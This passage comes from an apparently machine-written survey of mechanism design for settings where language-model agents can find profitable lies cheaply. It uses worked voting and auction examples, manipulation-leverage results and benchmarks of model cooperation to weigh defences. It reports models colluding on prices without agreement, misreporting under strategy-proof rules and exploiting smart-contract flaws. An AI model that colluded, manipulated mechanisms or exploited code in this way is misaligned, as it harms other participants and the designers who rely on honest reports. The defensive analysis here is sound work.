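where p is the chance that the lie works, G is what she gains over honesty if it does, L is what she loses if it fails, and c is the cost of finding it. Suppose a successful lie gains her 10, a failed one costs her 4, and the lie works 60 percent of the time. The left side is then 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. If she has to pay a consultant 20 to work out the lie, she does better to be honest. If a language model works it out for 0.05, she does better to lie.

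Now suppose she knows less about the other reports, and her best lie works only 25 percent of the time. The left side is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so she should stay honest even if c is 0. In general, she should lie only if p is above (L + c)/(G + L). When c is 20, no p is high enough, because even a lie certain to work gains only 10. When c is 0.05, the threshold is 29 percent. So a lack of information can still protect the mechanism when computing a lie is easy.

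Secrecy deters her only while discovering the other reports costs more than about 2.5. If she could find out in advance whether the lie would work, she would tell it only in the 25 percent of cases where it does, and gain 2.5 on average. Secrecy offers little protection against safe manipulations, where L is zero. A safe lie that works 1 percent of the time still gains 0.1 on average, twice the cost of asking the model.

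The other two barriers fit into the same inequality. A participant who dislikes lying can add her discomfort to c. A participant who needs a partner has to share G, and p falls if the partner might back out.

This analysis applies to a participant who judges p correctly. An agent that believes p is 60 percent when it is actually 25 percent will lie and lose 0.5 on average. As c falls, a designer should expect more failed lies as well as more successful ones.

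### What to assume about each barrier

The last row of the table covers attacks on the software, which bypass the four barriers altogether.

| Barrier | What designers often assumed | What the evidence on models supports | What to assume now | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Few people can work out a profitable lie | A short program can try every report in a small mechanism; skill without tools varies widely | Anyone can find the best lie if a program can search the possible reports | Tests in which models that can run code still fail |
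| Information | Participants know little about the other reports | Partial information is enough under some rules; models often misjudge how others will act | Participants know whatever is public, has leaked or follows from past records | Evidence that models predict real reports well, or that they cannot |
| Unwillingness | Most people would rather be honest | Honesty varies with the model, the wording and the user's instructions | Honest defaults help only where harm takes many manipulators | Models that stay honest whatever their users ask |
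| Coordination | Rivals cannot find or trust one another | Some pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement, but few punish price cuts | Small groups may coordinate without communicating | Studies of language models in real markets |
| Software | Somebody else's problem | Models can exploit flaws in real smart contracts | Attackers will search the code for flaws | Proof that the running code follows the published rules |

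The computation row has changed the most. In a small election where the other ballots are known, c is close to zero for anyone whose model can run code. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues has no results for language models yet, but a designer can tell without them that the search takes little computation.

Unwillingness is harder to judge. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Many were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for the two sides together in 98 percent of these dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 percent. Newer models were not always more cooperative. GPT-4o chose that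 action in 79 percent of the dilemmas and GPT-5.2 in 59 percent.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six recent models on four dilemmas presented as games with numerical payoffs. All six always acted selfishly when they played only once. The difference between the two studies may come from the setting, since a defence minister in a story has reasons for restraint that a player collecting points lacks. Neither study tested misreporting, so the evidence is indirect. But behaviour varied so much between models and settings that a designer who relies on a model's scruples has to check them again for each new model and use.

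Tewolde and colleagues also tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Binding contracts and mediators were the most effective. In a contract, players agree to pay one another depending on what they do. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for everyone who delegates to it. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed.

These findings also apply to cooperation the designer doesn't want, such as the collusion among pricing agents that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) mentions. Regularly changing who competes with whom might make such cooperation harder. A platform that lets agents sign binding contracts might make it easier, because a bidder in the earlier painting auction could then sell a promise to bid zero without anyone having to trust him.

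### How many votes a lie is worth

Once lies are easy to find, designers can still rank voting rules by how much a lie achieves, but no longer by how much computation it takes to find one. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures what a lie achieves by its manipulation leverage, the number of extra honest copies of a voter's ballot needed, in the worst case, to do as well for her as her best manipulation.

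Their main example, with 13 voters and four candidates, looks like this:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the manipulator) | w, x, y, z |
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 3 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |
| 5 | z, y, x, w |

If everyone votes honestly, z, the manipulator's last choice, wins under both Borda and instant runoff. If she instead submits the ranking y, w, x, z, then y wins under both rules.

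Under Borda, z beats y by 27 points to 26 when she votes honestly. Her lie raises y's score to 28. Each extra honest copy of her ballot would give y one point and z none, so the lie raises y's score as much as two extra honest votes would.

Under instant runoff, her lie saves y from elimination. Candidates w and x drop out, x's three supporters move to y, and y beats z by 7 votes to 6. Extra honest copies of her ballot cannot save y, because they all count for w. Once w has enough votes to survive the first round, x and y tie for last place. If the tie-break eliminates y, y's supporters move to z, and x's supporters follow when x drops out. That gives z 12 votes, so w needs 13 to be sure of winning. Her original ballot provides one of them, so it takes 12 extra copies to guarantee a result at least as good as the lie.

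Extra copies can also backfire under instant runoff. In another example from Berker and colleagues, with 27 voters, adding between 2 and 6 copies elects the voter's second choice, but adding between 8 and 18 elects her last choice. Their definition therefore requires that the result stay at least as good for her as the result of the lie if more copies join.

The table gives the leverage of several rules for n voters and m candidates.

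| Rule | Leverage | With 1,001 voters and 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Minimax | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 750 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |
| Veto | unlimited | no number is enough |

Borda's leverage is low because one ballot can change the gap between two candidates only slightly. Suppose a voter prefers a to b. Her honest ballot gives a at least one point more than b, and no ballot can give a more than m − 1 points more. A lie can therefore improve a's position against b by at most m − 2 points. Each extra copy of her honest ballot improves it by at least one point, so m − 2 copies do at least as much as the lie. Under veto, an honest ballot gives her first and second choices the same score, so extra copies cannot help the first overtake the second.

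Berker and colleagues also prove a lower bound for rules that treat voters equally and let every candidate win under some combination of votes. If such a rule's leverage stays below a fixed limit however many people vote, that limit is at least m − 2, where m is the number of candidates. (GPT-6.1 Sol produced the general construction of the proof.) Borda therefore achieves the lowest possible limit. Nobody knows whether any rule's leverage grows with the electorate but less than proportionally. Plurality does better than Borda in small committees with many candidates. With 5 voters and 10 candidates, plurality's leverage is 2 and Borda's is 8.

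To relate leverage to the cost of lying, suppose a voter can drive like-minded neighbours to the polls at a cost of 3 each. In a 13-voter election with four candidates, two neighbours always do as well as her best lie under Borda, so finding a lie is never worth more than 6 to her. Under instant runoff, it might be worth up to 36. A cost of 20 would therefore deter her under Borda but perhaps not under instant runoff. A cost of 0.05 might deter her under neither, because low leverage limits what a lie can achieve but doesn't prevent lying.

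### Why two measures disagree

Leverage ranks Borda first and instant runoff near the bottom, but the small neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained on partial information exploited Borda easily and had much more trouble with instant runoff.

The two studies measure different things. Holliday and colleagues measured average gains, which depend heavily on how often a voter can tell that a lie will work. Leverage compares the best lie with extra honest votes in the worst case, assuming the voter has already found the lie. Berker and colleagues see no clear correlation between leverage and other measures, and they cite several studies in which Borda was open to manipulation more often than other rules.

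A committee that can keep its ballots secret therefore has a reason to prefer instant runoff or Minimax, which also resisted manipulation by the networks. If members know one another's preferences well, or the ballots might leak, Borda limits the damage a single voter can do. But that limit does not apply to groups, such as the two camps that buried each other's candidate in the earlier 209-voter election.

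### Changing the rules and how people learn them

A strategy-proof mechanism makes G zero or less for every lie, so p and c no longer matter. Where a good one exists, as in school choice, it is the most reliable response. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that the guarantee is narrower than people often assume. No reasonable voting rule with three or more candidates is strategy-proof unless it uses chance. Strategy-proofness can also reduce efficiency. In the earlier example, deferred acceptance left Ana and Ben each preferring the other's school.

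Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms reduce mistakes too, at least in auctions, but they exist for fewer problems and can take longer to run. In Zhu and colleagues' clock auctions, the price rose 50 cents at a time, so a bidder with a value of $40 could face about 80 decisions instead of one. Each decision adds to the cost if it requires a call to a language model.

Explaining why honesty is safe takes almost no effort, but the explanation has to be accurate. In one of Zhu and colleagues' matching prompts, a student who turned down a school was told that it "remains available", but another student could take it before her next turn. The true guarantee is that if the school isn't her favourite, she can turn it down, keep answering honestly and end up somewhere at least as good. A capable model that noticed the difference might stop trusting the rest of the explanation.

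If a designer has to keep a manipulable rule, adding chance can lower p, the probability that a lie succeeds. Suppose the lie from the start of this section works 60 percent of the time under a voting rule. The designer announces that a coin toss after voting will decide between this rule and random ballot, which draws one voter's ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. Random ballot is strategy-proof, so the lie can work only when the coin selects the original rule, and its chance of success falls to 30 percent. If a failed lie still leaves the voter 4 worse off, the left side of the inequality falls from 4.4 to 0.2. Using random ballot slightly more than half the time would make the lie unprofitable even when the right side is only 0.05.

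The drawback of random ballot is a worse outcome in some elections. In the 209-voter election, it would have had a 7/209 chance, or about 3 percent, of electing the unpopular outsider. Participants also have to trust that the draw is fair.

### Hiding the other reports

Keeping reports secret until everyone has submitted also lowers p, but it reduces transparency. Participants may find it harder to check the result or to learn how to choose well.

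Publishing less detail does not always protect against manipulation. Holliday and colleagues' networks manipulated plurality about as profitably when they knew only the order of the candidates as when they knew exactly how many first-place votes each candidate had. For most other rules, knowing the exact margins in head-to-head contests helped the networks little more than knowing only the winners. A designer who replaces exact polling figures with a ranking may therefore withhold information the public wants without making manipulation much harder. Records from past years can also weaken the protection, since a model can use them to simulate this year's reports.

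### Checking identities, agents and behaviour

Identity checks protect against false-name reports. In the earlier auction of two items, a bidder who valued the pair at 80 got it for nothing by bidding under two names. He would have paid a registration fee twice, so a fee above 40 per name would have made the scheme unprofitable. A small fee would not have stopped him, and one that large might have kept honest bidders away. Checking documents works better, but it takes away some of participants' privacy and excludes people who lack the right papers.

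Low leverage makes identity checks more important. Under Borda with four candidates, a voter with two extra identities can cast three honest ballots and do at least as well as she would with her best lie on a single ballot. She doesn't need to calculate anything or find out how others will vote.

A platform could also limit shared agents. It could bar an operator from representing rival participants, which would help stop the operator from passing one client's bid to another. The case for capping how many participants use the same model is weaker. In the pricing experiments described earlier, markets with a mixture of models were not reliably less collusive than those with copies of one model. A cap could also be unfair under the Boston rule, because families without access to the best model would be in the same position as those outside the West Zone group.

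If a platform detects a lie with probability q and imposes a fine F, monitoring subtracts an expected penalty of qF from the left side of the inequality. If a participant expects to gain 4.4 from a lie that costs 0.05 to find, the expected penalty must be at least 4.35 to deter them. A platform that detects 5 percent of lies would therefore need a fine of at least 87.

Detection is the main difficulty, because a false ranking looks just like an honest ranking from someone with different tastes. A platform that punishes unusual reports will punish some honest people. Monitoring is more promising when the truth comes out later, as with a contractor's actual costs, or when agents discuss their plans in messages that somebody can read.

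Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also suggest auditing prompts and, where the stakes are high, banning models from voting on their own. A ban may reduce the number of manipulators, but voters could still ask a model for advice.

### Attacks on the software

All these responses assume that the software applies the rules correctly to the reports it receives. An attacker who can alter ballots, change the tie-break or read bids early does not need to find a profitable misreport.

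Strategy-proofness does not protect bidders from someone who can read the sealed bids and add false ones. In the second-price auction with bidders who value the item at 10, 7 and 4, the winner should pay 7. Someone working for the seller who can read the bids can add a false bid of 9.99 and make her pay almost her full value. A threat model therefore needs to list separately who can read, change or delay the reports, and who can change the program.

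In the smart-contract tests described earlier, models exploited real flaws and were less successful at repairing them, which suggests that designers should take this line seriously. A designer can have a second program recompute each outcome, keep a tamper-proof record of sealed reports, and publish the code. Publishing the code also lets participants test lies on it, but this does no harm if the rule is strategy-proof and the program is correct, because a participant acting alone cannot profit from lying.

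### The case against assuming the worst

A designer who assumes that every participant is fully informed, calculates perfectly and has no scruples may give up a great deal to prevent attacks that never happen. By the bounds described earlier, a false-name-proof auction of nine items can guarantee at most a fifth of the best possible total value, and a strategy-proof method for combining ten raters' preferences can guarantee at most a tenth of the best average benefit.

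Abandoning formal rules altogether would probably be worse than keeping rules that some agents can exploit. Hoshino and colleagues compared markets run by matching rules with markets in which language models negotiated freely, and the rules generally produced more stable and efficient assignments.

Another objection is that defences against strong agents may not protect weak ones. A strategy-proof mechanism protects participants only if they report honestly, and the older models that Zhu and colleagues tested often didn't. A user can make this worse with a seemingly sensible instruction. When the prompt told bidders to be risk-averse, their average error in second-price auctions rose from $3.20 to $4.71, even though bidding their true value was already the safest choice.

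Simple rules partly answer this second objection, because they give strong agents nothing to exploit and make honesty easier for weak agents to find. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* proves that in five well-known strategy-proof mechanisms, including the second-price auction, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, an agent can find the honest report just by comparing each report with its neighbours. Suppose a bidder values an item at $40 and is considering a bid of $35. Raising it to $36 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly $35, in which case she now wins and gains $5. Each further step up to $40 can help her in the same way. Above $40, raising the bid can't gain her anything and may make her win the item at a loss.

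This doesn't guarantee that a model will make the comparison. Top trading cycles has the same property, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash misreported fairly often under it. Models were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship, which is easier to understand. A designer choosing between strategy-proof rules should therefore give weight to how easily participants can understand them, and test the explanation on both weak and strong models.

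The efficiency objection still applies to simple mechanisms. A school board gives up little by choosing deferred acceptance over the Boston rule. But an auctioneer selling nine items might give up most of the value by ruling out false names completely, so they could reasonably keep VCG and check bidders' identities instead.
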